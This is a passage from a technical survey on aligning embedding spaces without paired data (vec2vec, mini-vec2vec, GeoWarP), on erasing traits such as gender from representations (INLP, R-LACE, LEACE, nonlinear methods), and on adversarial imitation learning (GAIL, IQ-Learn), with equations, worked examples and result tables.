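| 2, 1, 3 | 0.9·0.5 + 0.2·0.2 + 0.5·0.9 | 0.94 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0.9·0.2 + 0.2·0.5 + 0.5·0.9 | 0.73 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.9·0.9 + 0.2·0.2 + 0.5·0.5 | 1.10 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.9·0.2 + 0.2·0.9 + 0.5·0.5 | 0.61 |

The best matching pairs centre 1 with 3, centre 2 with 1 and centre 3 with 2. It is the only one under which all three similarities agree.

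With 20 clusters there are about $2.4\times10^{18}$ matchings, too many to list. Dar uses a search called 2-opt, which starts from some matching and swaps two partners whenever that raises the score. In the example, it could start at 1, 2, 3 with a score of 0.73, swap the last two partners to reach 1.01, then swap the first two to reach 1.10. On larger problems, the search can stop at a matching that no single swap improves, even though a better one exists. Dar therefore runs it 30 times and keeps the matching with the highest score, a choice that requires no pairs.

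Some of the 30 clusterings will still produce wrong matchings. Dar reduces the effect of these errors by joining the results instead of choosing one, because wrong matchings tend to differ from run to run while correct ones reinforce each other. Hoshen and Wolf, by contrast, ran their whole word-translation method 500 times and kept a single result.

Step 6 uses averaging because the second collection has no vector for the same sentence. It does have many vectors for sentences on similar subjects, and their average roughly estimates where the missing vector would be.

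### Refinement and results

The first rotation is crude. Across the 20 translations, the average cosine similarity between a translated vector and its true target was between 0.22 and 0.44. Dar refines it by rotating a sample of 10,000 vectors, averaging the 50 nearest neighbours of each in the other space, and applying Procrustes again. The new rotation $W_{\text{new}}$ only partly replaces the old one:

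$$W\leftarrow\tfrac12W+\tfrac12W_{\text{new}}.$$

The average of two rotations is generally not a rotation, so the final map is linear but only approximately orthogonal. After 50 to 100 rounds, the similarity was between 0.48 and 0.70 and hardly varied between runs. A final step divides the first set into 500 clusters, uses their translated centres as starting points for k-means in the second set, and fits a rotation to the resulting pairs. This raised most of the similarities slightly, but repeating it slightly worsened the alignment.

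Dar ran each translation three times, with about 26,000 passages per encoder instead of a million. Mean accuracy was between 0.96 and 1.00, and each run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. On the two hardest translations for vec2vec, between E5 and GTR, Dar's method scored 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.82 and 0.84 for vec2vec. From Stella to GTR, vec2vec did better, with 1.00 against 0.96. Dar took the vec2vec scores from the original paper, so the comparison is between the average of three classical runs and the best of several adversarial ones.

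With 20 clusters, the classical method often settled on a poorer solution for one pair of encoders, GTR and GTE, with an accuracy of about 90 per cent. Dar therefore used 30 clusters for this pair, which made such failures rarer but did not eliminate them in the direction from GTR to GTE. A user without test pairs would not have known that this adjustment was needed. The failures were still mild compared with those of vec2vec, whose failed runs can be close to random.

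Making embeddings easier to translate also increases the risk from a leaked database of them. Jha and colleagues extracted some information from up to 80 per cent of a sample of company emails using only the translated embeddings.

### GeoWarP

A year later, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*, improved the cluster matching and extended it to images. Their method, GeoWarP, uses the same settings for every kind of data. It draws 10,000 vectors from each set, forms 30 clusters in each, and matches the centres with a stronger solver called MPOpt. It repeats this 30 times with new samples and averages the results in one matrix,

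$$M=\frac{1}{30\cdot30}\sum_{s=1}^{30}A_s^\top P_sB_s,$$

where the rows of $A_s$ and $B_s$ are the cluster centres from repetition $s$ and $P_s$ puts the second set of centres in the matched order.

The score for a vector $x$ from the first set and a vector $y$ from the second is then $x^\top My$. To compute it, we multiply the similarity of $x$ to each centre by the similarity of $y$ to that centre's partner, then average the products over all matched pairs. The score is high when $x$ and $y$ are close to the same matched centres, so it uses nearly the same information as Dar's lists of similarities.

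GeoWarP uses linear assignment, in blocks of up to 10,000 vectors, to turn these scores into one-to-one pseudo-pairs, and fits the first rotation to them. It then alternates 100 times between assignment and Procrustes on random batches, the procedure Grave and colleagues used for words.

To measure error, Schnaus and colleagues count how many wrong candidates lie closer to a translated vector than the correct one does, as a share of all wrong candidates. They average this share over the test set, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On ten translations between text encoders, with five seeds each, the mean errors were:

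| Method | Mean error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| vec2vec | 0.4094 | 0.1628 |
| mini-vec2vec | 0.0003 | 0.0015 |
| GeoWarP | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |

The high error for vec2vec is an average that includes failed seeds, whereas Jha and colleagues had reported their best runs. Schnaus and colleagues average over seeds because a user without pairs can't tell which one worked. They also used 250,000 passages per encoder instead of a million. Failed seeds may not explain the whole difference, however. From GTE to E5, where vec2vec was supposedly stable and unchanged vectors already work, its error was 0.29. Failed seeds alone would produce that error only if most of the five had failed, so these runs may have been weaker than the original ones.

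The gap between the two classical methods comes almost entirely from the GTR-to-GTE translation, which Dar had found difficult. The correct match there had an average rank of 20.6 with mini-vec2vec and 1.1 with GeoWarP. Mini-vec2vec was slightly better on several other pairs.

Both Dar and Schnaus et al. replaced the adversary, but they also replaced flexible networks with a map that is a rotation or close to one, so neither study isolates the adversary's effect. Conneau et al. had trained an adversary with only a rotation as its generator for word translation, but neither study tested that combination on sentences. Some of vec2vec's instability may therefore come from its networks being too flexible.

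### Why earlier classical methods failed

Schnaus and colleagues compared several ways of finding the first matches. In each case they used the same procedure to turn the matches into a rotation, and did not refine the result. They tested the methods on text embedded with GTR and GTE, captioned photographs embedded with one image encoder and one language model, and about a thousand cells measured in two ways.

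| First step | Text | Images and captions | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 0.503 | 0.265 | 0.321 |
| Sorted similarity profiles | 0.499 | 0.472 | 0.351 |
| Gromov-Wasserstein, random start | 0.455 | 0.432 | 0.209 |
| Gromov-Wasserstein, uniform start | 0.527 | 0.316 | 0.222 |
| 30 clusters, matched by 2-opt | 0.070 | 0.092 | 0.221 |
| 30 clusters, matched by MPOpt | 0.000 | 0.076 | 0.216 |

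On text, every method that matched individual vectors directly stayed near chance. On images and captions, these methods did somewhat better but were still far behind cluster matching. On the small cell data set, Gromov-Wasserstein did as well as cluster matching, so direct matching does not always fail.

The comparison is a little unfair to the methods from word translation, because refinement turned some of their nearly useless first matches into good translations. The same might happen with sentences, though first matches with an error of 0.499 contain very little information that refinement could use.

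Using few clusters makes the matching problem small enough to solve well. On a benchmark for matching image classes with their names, MPOpt found the provably best matching for up to 40 classes. It took 45 seconds with 30 classes, 417 seconds with 50, and almost four hours with 100. Averaging thousands of vectors into 30 centres also removes much of the noise in their positions.

A better solver also helps. With 30 clusters, replacing 2-opt with MPOpt reduced the error on text from 0.070 to less than 0.001 for the pair of encoders on which 2-opt performs worst. The benefit is usually smaller, because 2-opt does better on other pairs and refinement can correct much of its error.

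Repeating the clustering mainly improves reliability. With one clustering, the text error averaged 0.103, with a standard deviation of 0.201, because some seeds did well while others failed. With 30, the average fell to 0.0003 and the standard deviation to 0.0002. On images and captions, going from one clustering to 30 reduced the error from 0.148 to 0.076, and using 100 reduced it to 0.064.

Refinement was unnecessary for text once the first matches were good. On images and captions, refinement reduced the error from 0.076 to 0.020, while Dar's version reached 0.046. For sentences, unlike for words, improving the first step mattered more than improving refinement.

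### Images and captions

Images and text are harder to align because their embeddings share mainly broad structure. When Schnaus and colleagues clustered photographs and their captions jointly, the two models' similarities matched much more closely between cluster centres than within clusters. Most of the match was present in the first ten principal components. An alignment based on this structure can connect pictures of kitchens with captions about kitchens, but it may not find the caption for a particular kitchen.

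The experiment combined seven image encoders with three language models. The training images came from half of a collection of about 83,000 photographs and the text came from the captions of the other half, so no photograph's own caption was in the training text. GeoWarP's average error over the 21 combinations was 0.154, compared with 0.223 for mini-vec2vec. GeoWarP was better in 17 of them, and vec2vec was mostly close to chance.

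CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images, had an error of 0.0006. With 40,504 test photographs, this means that CLIP ranks about 24 wrong candidates ahead of the correct one on average, while GeoWarP ranks about 6,200. Alignment without pairs is therefore far from replacing CLIP.

GeoWarP preserves some meaning when it maps images into the language model's space. For CIFAR-10, the nearest class name was correct for 47.4 per cent of images, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. When the photographs and captions came from different collections, the error rose only to 0.236, so the method does not need images and captions from the same data set.

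Whether the alignment works can depend on the choice of language model. One way to embed a caption is to have a language model describe the scene and then average its internal vectors. This worked well for short captions. With long, detailed captions, no method reliably aligned these embeddings with images, although other text encoders worked on the same captions.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) changed the text encoder instead of the matching. It trained a small encoder to give similar vectors to different descriptions of the same scene. On the benchmark from Schnaus and colleagues, without image-caption pairs, the correct class was among the top five for 64 per cent of images from 100 ImageNet classes. The best earlier result was 56 per cent, with language models of up to 8 billion parameters. The new method still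 needs some supervision, because its training data must identify descriptions of the same scene.

### Other kinds of data

Schnaus and colleagues also applied GeoWarP to scientific data. They compared its error with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely the similarities within one set of vectors agree with those in the other. CKA is 1 when they agree exactly, up to scale.

| Data | CKA | GeoWarP error |
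|---|---|---|
| Brain scans of two people | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Gene activity and DNA accessibility in blood cells | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Gene activity and surface proteins in cells | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| Human and mouse gene activity | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Tissue images and gene activity | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Mass spectra and molecules | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Galaxy images and galaxy spectra | 0.18 | 0.57 |

Across 14 such pairs, CKA explained 69 per cent of the variance in the error. All six pairs with near-chance results had a CKA of at most 0.25. But a high CKA doesn't guarantee success. For gene activity and surface proteins, CKA was 0.96, yet the error varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.13.

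On brain scans, GeoWarP had an error of 0.033, about the same as the 0.035 of a specialised method from *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026). The specialised method first finds a rotation between each pair of people, then replaces these with one rotation per person into a common space. Rotating from person A to B and then to C should give the same result as rotating directly from A to C, and enforcing this consistency raised the share of scans matched to the right image from 78 to 82 per cent.

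As with the related text encoders, some data need no alignment method. When the same encoder can process both kinds of input, such as ordinary and infrared photographs, subtracting each set's mean and rescaling may be enough. This beat GeoWarP in four of five such tests and came within 0.001 of it in the fifth. On recordings of two speakers reading the same sentences, it made no errors, while GeoWarP's error was 0.265.

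### When the geometry determines the answer

Means and covariances may contain no information about the rotation between two sets of vectors. Suppose both sets have mean zero and identity covariance $I$, which many training methods encourage. Rotating one set by any $Q$ leaves its mean at zero and its covariance at $QIQ^\top=I$. Balestriero and LeCun point out that $k$ known pairs determine the rotation in $k$ dimensions if their vectors span the space. Without pairs, a method has to use finer structure, such as the positions of clusters.

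That structure must not be symmetrical. If all three similarities in the earlier example were 0.5 in both sets, all six matchings would have the same score and no solver could identify the correct one. *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this condition. If two models assign the same distances to the data, those distances and the distribution of the data determine the map between the models if and only if the data have no symmetry. Data spread evenly over a sphere do not meet this condition, because every rotation leaves their distribution unchanged.

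Exact symmetry is rare, and Syrota and colleagues showed that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can remove it. But with limited data, near-symmetry may be just as harmful. In one GeoWarP run on cells from four cell lines, the clusters in the two kinds of measurement lined up, but the method had matched two of the cell lines to each other. Even when the correct matching is the only optimum, a solver may not find it because the problem is non-convex.

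The assumption that the models assign the same distances is also strong. Two models trained with different losses can stretch or bend their spaces differently, so that no rotation maps one onto the other. Syrota and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring distances along the surface of the original data instead of directly between embeddings. Their method aligned image models and cell models for which ordinary distances had failed. But it needs access to the models, so it can't be used with only a list of vectors.

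A map that works on one kind of text may also fail on another. In *Generalizable and Composable Multi-Model Embedding Translation*, Yang and Cao found that existing translators became unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, and that mixing several models or chaining translations reduced their recall by 7.2 to 92.3 per cent.

### Checking an alignment without pairs

A user can't compute the CKA of two unpaired collections, because it requires the same items on both sides. Schnaus and colleagues say there is currently no reliable way to tell from unpaired data alone whether two spaces are similar enough to align. Consistent results across seeds don't prove that they are. GeoWarP's error on galaxy images and spectra barely varied between seeds, but at about 0.57 it was slightly worse than random matching every time.

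The value of the objective gives a partial check in easier cases. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026), in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, search directly for a rotation $R$ that maximises

$$J(R)=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\alpha_{ij}^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the angle between the rotated vector $i$ from one set and vector $j$ from the other. This has the same form as the mixed term in the squared MMD. The other two terms compare vectors within each set, so a rotation leaves them unchanged.

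They ran gradient ascent from 50 random starts and kept the rotation with the highest value of $J$. To test it, they joined the first layers of one small image classifier to the last layers of another. On CIFAR-10, the combined network classified 72.8 per cent of images correctly, compared with 73.5 per cent for a Procrustes rotation fitted to 1,024 known pairs. Runs with high values of $J$ had good alignments, so a user could keep restarting until a run reached a high value. On CLIP embeddings and word vectors, the search often needed known pairs to produce anything useful.

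A few pairs help with both problems. When Schnaus and colleagues gave GeoWarP up to 20 image-caption pairs, its error was 14 to 28 times lower than that of the best competing method given the same pairs. A simple rotation fitted to the pairs alone needed 1,000 of them to come close to GeoWarP.

The pairs can be used to test the result even if none of them go into training. Under random matching, the error for a single pair is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average over 20 pairs has a standard error of about 0.065. GeoWarP's typical error on images and captions is 0.154, and an average that low would be more than five standard errors below the 0.5 expected by chance.

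## Can a trait be removed from a representation without an adversary?

Concept erasure is meant to remove one trait from an embedding and keep the rest, whereas translation is meant to preserve everything. The vector for a job applicant's biography may encode gender, and the vector for a medical note may encode which hospital it came from. A classifier using these vectors can rely on the trait even if nobody supplied it as an input. The usual test of an erasure method is to train a new classifier, the attacker, to recover the trait from the altered vectors.

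### An adversary that loses too easily

The adversarial method trains three networks together. An encoder $h$ turns a text $x$ into a vector, a task classifier $c$ predicts the label $y$ from that vector, and an adversary $a$ tries to predict the trait $z$. The adversary minimises its own loss $L(a(h(x)),z)$, while the encoder and the task classifier minimise

$$L(c(h(x)),y)-\lambda\,L(a(h(x)),z).$$

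In practice, a gradient-reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary flips the sign of the adversary's gradient before it reaches the encoder.

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested this method on tweets. The tasks were to predict a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. The traits to be removed were race (inferred largely from dialect), gender and age. During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, which is what guessing would score on each trait. They then froze the encoder and trained an attacker with the same architecture on the same tweets.

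| Task and trait | Attacker's accuracy without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mention, race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention, gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mention, age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

On tweets not used to train the sentiment encoder, the attacker recovered race from the encoder with 59.7 per cent accuracy. Using five adversaries at once reduced the attacker's original accuracy of 56.0 per cent to 54.8, but with ten the sentiment classifier could not learn. Raising $\lambda$ to 5 also left the classifier at chance.

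A likely explanation is that the encoder only has to defeat the current adversary, which it can do by changing how it encodes the trait instead of removing it. A new classifier can then learn the new encoding. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) later reported a more extreme failure. They trained BERT to predict professions from online biographies, with an adversary for gender. The adversary ended near chance, but a new classifier recovered gender with over 99 per cent accuracy.

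### Projecting the trait away

Linear methods edit the encoder's output vectors without changing the encoder. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduces iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to predict the trait, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats until no linear classifier can predict the trait. Each classifier trains on fixed data, so the encoder and classifier don't have to keep adapting to each other.

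On word vectors for male- and female-associated words, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100 to 49.3 per cent. But each round deletes a dimension, which may contain other information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) achieved comparable protection by deleting only one direction, the difference between the two groups' means, and disturbed the rest of the space less.

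R-LACE, the method from *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, returns to a min-max game with a much weaker adversary. One player chooses a linear classifier $\theta$ to minimise the loss

$$\sum_n \ell\big(z_n,\;\theta^\top P x_n\big),$$

and the other chooses a projection $P$, which deletes $k$ directions, to maximise it. With squared error, the game has a closed-form solution, which deletes the covariance between the vectors and the trait. With the logistic loss it has none, so R-LACE also allows weighted averages of projections and alternates gradient steps between the players.

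The loss in this relaxed game is convex in both $\theta$ and $P$, and the player who chooses $P$ maximises it. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the game as convex-concave, but the guarantees of the reliable algorithms for that class do not apply, because they require the loss to be concave in $P$. The method still worked well on the biographies. The table gives results for BERT vectors, in per cent.

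| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 99.3 | 79.1 |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0 | 79.1 |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2 | 71.9 |
| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.5 | 78.9 |
| Always guessing the commonest answer | 53.5 | 30.0 |

### Zero covariance

The method in *LEACE* (2023), least-squares concept erasure, removes a trait without repeated rounds or an adversarial game. The paper proves that no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than the best constant guess if and only if every component of the vector has zero covariance with the trait. The theorem covers all convex losses. For a categorical trait, zero covariance means all groups have the same mean vector.

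For the logistic loss, the proof takes one derivative. Let $z$ be 0 or 1, let $\pi$ be the share of ones, and let the classifier predict the probability $s=1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)})$. The gradient of the average loss with respect to $w$ is $\mathbb{E}[(s-z)x]$. The best constant guess has $w=0$ and $s=\pi$, where the gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}[(\pi-z)x]=-\mathrm{Cov}(x,z).$$

The loss is convex, so the constant guess is a global minimum if this covariance is zero. If the covariance is not zero, some small step in $w$ lowers the loss.

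The theorem covers loss but not accuracy. Suppose three quarters of one group have the value 1 and the rest have $-3$, while three quarters of the other group have $-1$ and the rest have 3. Both groups have a mean of 0, yet guessing the group from the sign of the value is correct 75 per cent of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, which measures how well a classifier ranks members of one group above members of the other.

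### The smallest change that works

Many linear maps remove the covariance, so LEACE picks the one that moves the vectors least. Subtract the mean from the vectors, write $\Sigma$ for their covariance matrix and $c=\mathrm{Cov}(x,z)$ for a trait with two values, and let the map subtract $Ax$ from each vector. The new covariance with the trait is $c-Ac$, so the task is

$$\min_A\;\mathbb{E}\|Ax\|^2=\mathrm{Tr}(A\Sigma A^\top)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad Ac=c.$$

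Each row $a_i$ of $A$ is a separate problem: minimise $a_i^\top\Sigma a_i$ subject to $a_i\cdot c=c_i$. By Lagrange's method, $\Sigma a_i$ must be a multiple of $c$, and the constraint fixes the multiple. If $\Sigma$ is invertible, this gives

$$x\;\mapsto\;x-\frac{c^\top\Sigma^{-1}x}{c^\top\Sigma^{-1}c}\;c.$$

The map moves every vector along $c$. The distance depends on $c^\top\Sigma^{-1}x$, which up to scale is the least-squares prediction of the trait from $x$.

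For a worked example, let group A contain the points $(2,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, and group B the points $(0,1)$ and $(-2,-1)$. With $z=1$ for group A,

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad c=\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The formula subtracts $x_1-x_2$ from the first coordinate, so $(x_1,x_2)$ becomes $(x_2,x_2)$.

| Group | Original | LEACE | Deleting the difference in means | INLP, first round |
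|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| A | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| B | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| B | (−2, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1.5, −1.5) |

LEACE and deleting the difference in means both make the groups identical, but LEACE moves the points by an average squared distance of 1 instead of 2. The best direction for predicting a trait is generally not the one to delete. INLP deletes the direction $(1,-1)$, which separates the groups perfectly, but the group means still differ afterwards, so it needs a second round, which leaves every point at the origin.

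On the biographies, LEACE left a linear classifier unable to predict gender better than chance, and ran about a hundred times faster than R-LACE. Accuracy at predicting profession fell from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the profession classifier to the edited vectors raised the gap again to 0.158, so erasing gender does not guarantee equal treatment.

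Zero covariance across the whole collection also doesn't imply zero covariance within a subgroup, such as nurses. The INLP experiments addressed this by training each round's classifier on examples from one randomly chosen profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* imposes the zero-covariance condition within each class of the task.

LEACE takes little enough compute to apply at every layer of a language model. *LEACE* used the method to erase part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from LLaMA 7B. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, whereas deleting random directions left it at 0.69. This suggests that the model relies heavily on linearly encoded grammar.

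### When the trait is the source of the data

The same methods apply when the trait is a text's source, or domain. A domain-adversarial network (DANN) trains an encoder against a classifier that predicts the domain, in the hope that a task classifier will then work equally well in both domains.

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, matches covariances instead. If the two domains have covariance matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, it transforms each centred vector from the first domain by

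$$x\;\mapsto\;\Sigma_2^{1/2}\,\Sigma_1^{-1/2}\,x.$$

The factor $\Sigma_1^{-1/2}$ whitens the data, giving it variance 1 in every direction. The factor $\Sigma_2^{1/2}$ then recolours the data, giving it the second domain's covariance. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances 4 and 1 in the first domain and 1 and 9 in the second, the point $(2,1)$ becomes $(1,1)$ after whitening and $(1,3)$ after recolouring. A later version, Deep CORAL, adds the difference between the covariances to a network's training loss.

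In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) compared DANN, Deep CORAL and other methods on three tasks: finding drug abuse in clinical notes, predicting deaths from hospital records, and detecting hate speech. In the training data, the positive label was about four times as common in one source as in the other. In the test data, this relationship was reversed. The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and source, averaged over five seeds.

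| Method | Drug abuse | Mortality | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| DANN | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| DANN, conditional on the label | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Deep CORAL | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Downsampling | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

Downsampling, which discards training texts until the label is equally common in both sources, worked best. Neither the adversary nor covariance matching with Deep CORAL helped much. Deep CORAL also requires training, so the comparison does not test the whitening formula itself.

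Matching the sources as a whole conflicts with the task, because the positive label applied to about 20 per cent of training texts from one source and 80 per cent from the other. If the vectors had the same distribution in both sources, any classifier would predict the positive label equally often in both, and its error rates on the two sources would add up to at least 60 percentage points. Tan and colleagues derive a better condition, which matches the sources only among texts with the same label. The conditional version of DANN is designed to meet this condition but did no better, so the choice of condition can't be the whole explanation.

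### Nonlinear attackers

Linear erasure leaves information that a nonlinear classifier can use. For example, if one group's values are split equally between $-1$ and 1 and the other group's are all 0, both means are 0, but squaring the value identifies the group. After 35 rounds of INLP on the word vectors, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0 per cent accuracy. Another type of nonlinear classifier scored at chance on the same vectors, so one classifier's failure is weak evidence that the trait is gone. After R-LACE, both types of classifier scored above 90 per cent.

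An early response used a kernel to make the linear methods nonlinear. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) applies R-LACE's game to the features that a kernel defines. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) point out in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this protects only against attackers that are linear in those features.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) introduces LEOPARD, which matches the groups' whole distributions. It first applies a version of LEACE, then trains a projection to minimise the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the groups. The number of dimensions it keeps controls the trade-off between erasing the trait and preserving other information.

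Obliviator, the method that Akbari and colleagues propose, trains a nonlinear encoder to minimise the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). This measures the covariance between kernel features of the vector and kernel features of the trait:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}=\frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(KHLH),$$

where $K$ and $L$ contain the kernel values between all pairs of vectors and all pairs of traits, and $H$ subtracts the means. For a trait with two values, HSIC is the squared MMD between the groups times a constant. The formula replaces a search for the best kernel adversary, but the encoder's problem remains non-convex. Obliviator therefore trains a series of encoders, with an eigenvalue problem after each to bring out useful information that does not depend on the trait.

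Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use an autoencoder whose decoder receives the trait separately:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x-d(e(x),z)\|^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(e(x),z).$$

The encoder $e$ can drop the trait without making the reconstruction worse, because the decoder $d$ receives the trait separately. Giving the decoder a different value of the trait produces a vector for a changed text, such as the same biography with the other gender.

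The table compares these methods on BERT vectors for the biographies, with values in per cent. The first three rows come from Saillenfest and Lemberger. The rest are approximate and come from Simai and colleagues.

| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Obliviator | 56 | 56 |
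| Obliviator, using profession labels | 56 | 61 |
| Autoencoder with HSIC | 56 | 74 |

Even the best of these methods lowers profession accuracy by about six points, compared with about two for LEACE. Some loss is unavoidable when the trait and the task are correlated, but the amount also depends on the model that produced the vectors. Akbari and colleagues erased gender from the vectors of DeepSeek, a larger and newer language model, with only a mild loss when they used profession labels.

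None of these three methods trains an adversary, but they lack LEACE's guarantee. Simai and colleagues prove that their autoencoder removes the trait and keeps everything else if it reconstructs perfectly and HSIC is exactly zero across the whole population. The proof also assumes that the trait is independent of the remaining information, which is not true of gender and profession because they are correlated. Training on a finite sample may not achieve perfect reconstruction or zero population HSIC, so researchers still test the result by training new attackers.

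*LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can both stop every nonlinear attacker from recovering the trait and leave the vectors undamaged, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. In the worst case, the vectors could contain the trait in encrypted form, and the method would have to find it without the key.

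## Can imitation learning and causal estimation do without an adversary?

Imitation learning aims to reproduce an expert's behaviour, such as the walk of a simulated robot, from recorded demonstrations, without knowing the reward the expert was trying to earn. The learner is a policy $\pi(a\,|\,s)$, which gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. Its data keep changing because its actions determine which states it reaches next, whereas concept erasure works on a fixed set of vectors.

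The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which uses ordinary supervised learning to predict the expert's actions in the states the expert visited. Demonstrations rarely show how to recover from a mistake, so small errors can compound. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a three-state problem that lasts 100 steps. The only demonstration never enters one of the states, but a learner that copies it ends up there half the time. Cloning scored 54 on average, while methods that learn where actions lead scored 100.

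### A discriminator as the reward

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, applied the GAN objective to this problem. In their method, GAIL, the discriminator tries to separate the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's:

$$\min_\pi\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{E}[\log D(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1-D(s,a))]-\lambda H(\pi).$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_E$ is an average over the expert's pairs and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ over the learner's, and the entropy $H(\pi)$ is higher for more varied actions. Ho and Ermon equivalently give $D$ the opposite meaning. With the best discriminator, the policy minimises, apart from the entropy term, a Jensen-Shannon divergence, as in an image GAN.

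GAIL can't train the policy directly on the discriminator's gradient, because the environment determines which state follows each action. It therefore uses $-\log(1-D(s,a))$ as a reward and trains the policy by reinforcement learning. In each round, it runs the current policy, updates the discriminator, and then updates the policy with a step of limited size.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine control tasks, using demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. The table shows scores with the smallest data set for five of these tasks. Higher scores are better.

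| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Half-Cheetah | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Reacher | 4 | −11 | −67 | −4 |

GAIL needed few demonstrations but many simulator steps, taking 75 million on Humanoid compared with about 4,000 steps in the demonstrations. Behavioural cloning needs no simulator steps for training, and it did better on Reacher, where an entropy bonus raised GAIL's score only to −32. For the larger robots, the published spread covers repeated trials of a policy but not repeated training runs, so it doesn't show how much GAIL's results vary between seeds.

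GAIL's training curve can also look good when the imitation is poor. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) is a benchmark based on a table game in which players use pegs to hit a ball into a goal. GAIL's discriminator was 55 to 60 per cent accurate on it, close to the 50 per cent expected from perfect imitation. Yet the learner mostly stayed near the centre, and its goal ratio was 1.14, barely above the 1.05 for behavioural cloning.

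Performance also depends on how the discriminator's output becomes a reward. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used a language model to propose and combine formulas, and tested 200 of them. The best one was

$$r(\ell)=\tfrac12\,\sigma(\ell)\,(\tanh\ell+1),\qquad \sigma(\ell)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\ell}},$$

where $\ell$ is the logarithm of how much more common a state-action pair is in the expert's behaviour than in the learner's. At $\ell=-2$, which is typical of near-random behaviour, GAIL's reward is 0.127 and the new one is 0.002. The new formula beat GAIL on games outside the search, but only under three of five ways of regularising the discriminator. GAIL's own average over three games ranged from 0.32 with spectral normalisation to 0.85 with no regularisation, on a scale where the expert scores 1.

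### Replacing the game with one function

IQ-Learn starts from a closely related game, in which one player chooses a reward function $r$ and the other a policy:

$$\max_r\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_E[r]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-H(\pi)-\psi(r).$$

The reward should be high for the expert and low for the learner, and $\psi$ penalises extreme rewards. The policy's best response has a formula if we describe the problem with a value function $Q(s,a)$ instead of a reward. $Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward, including entropy bonuses, after action $a$ in state $s$, with each later step discounted by a factor $\gamma<1$. For a given $Q$, the best policy is a softmax:

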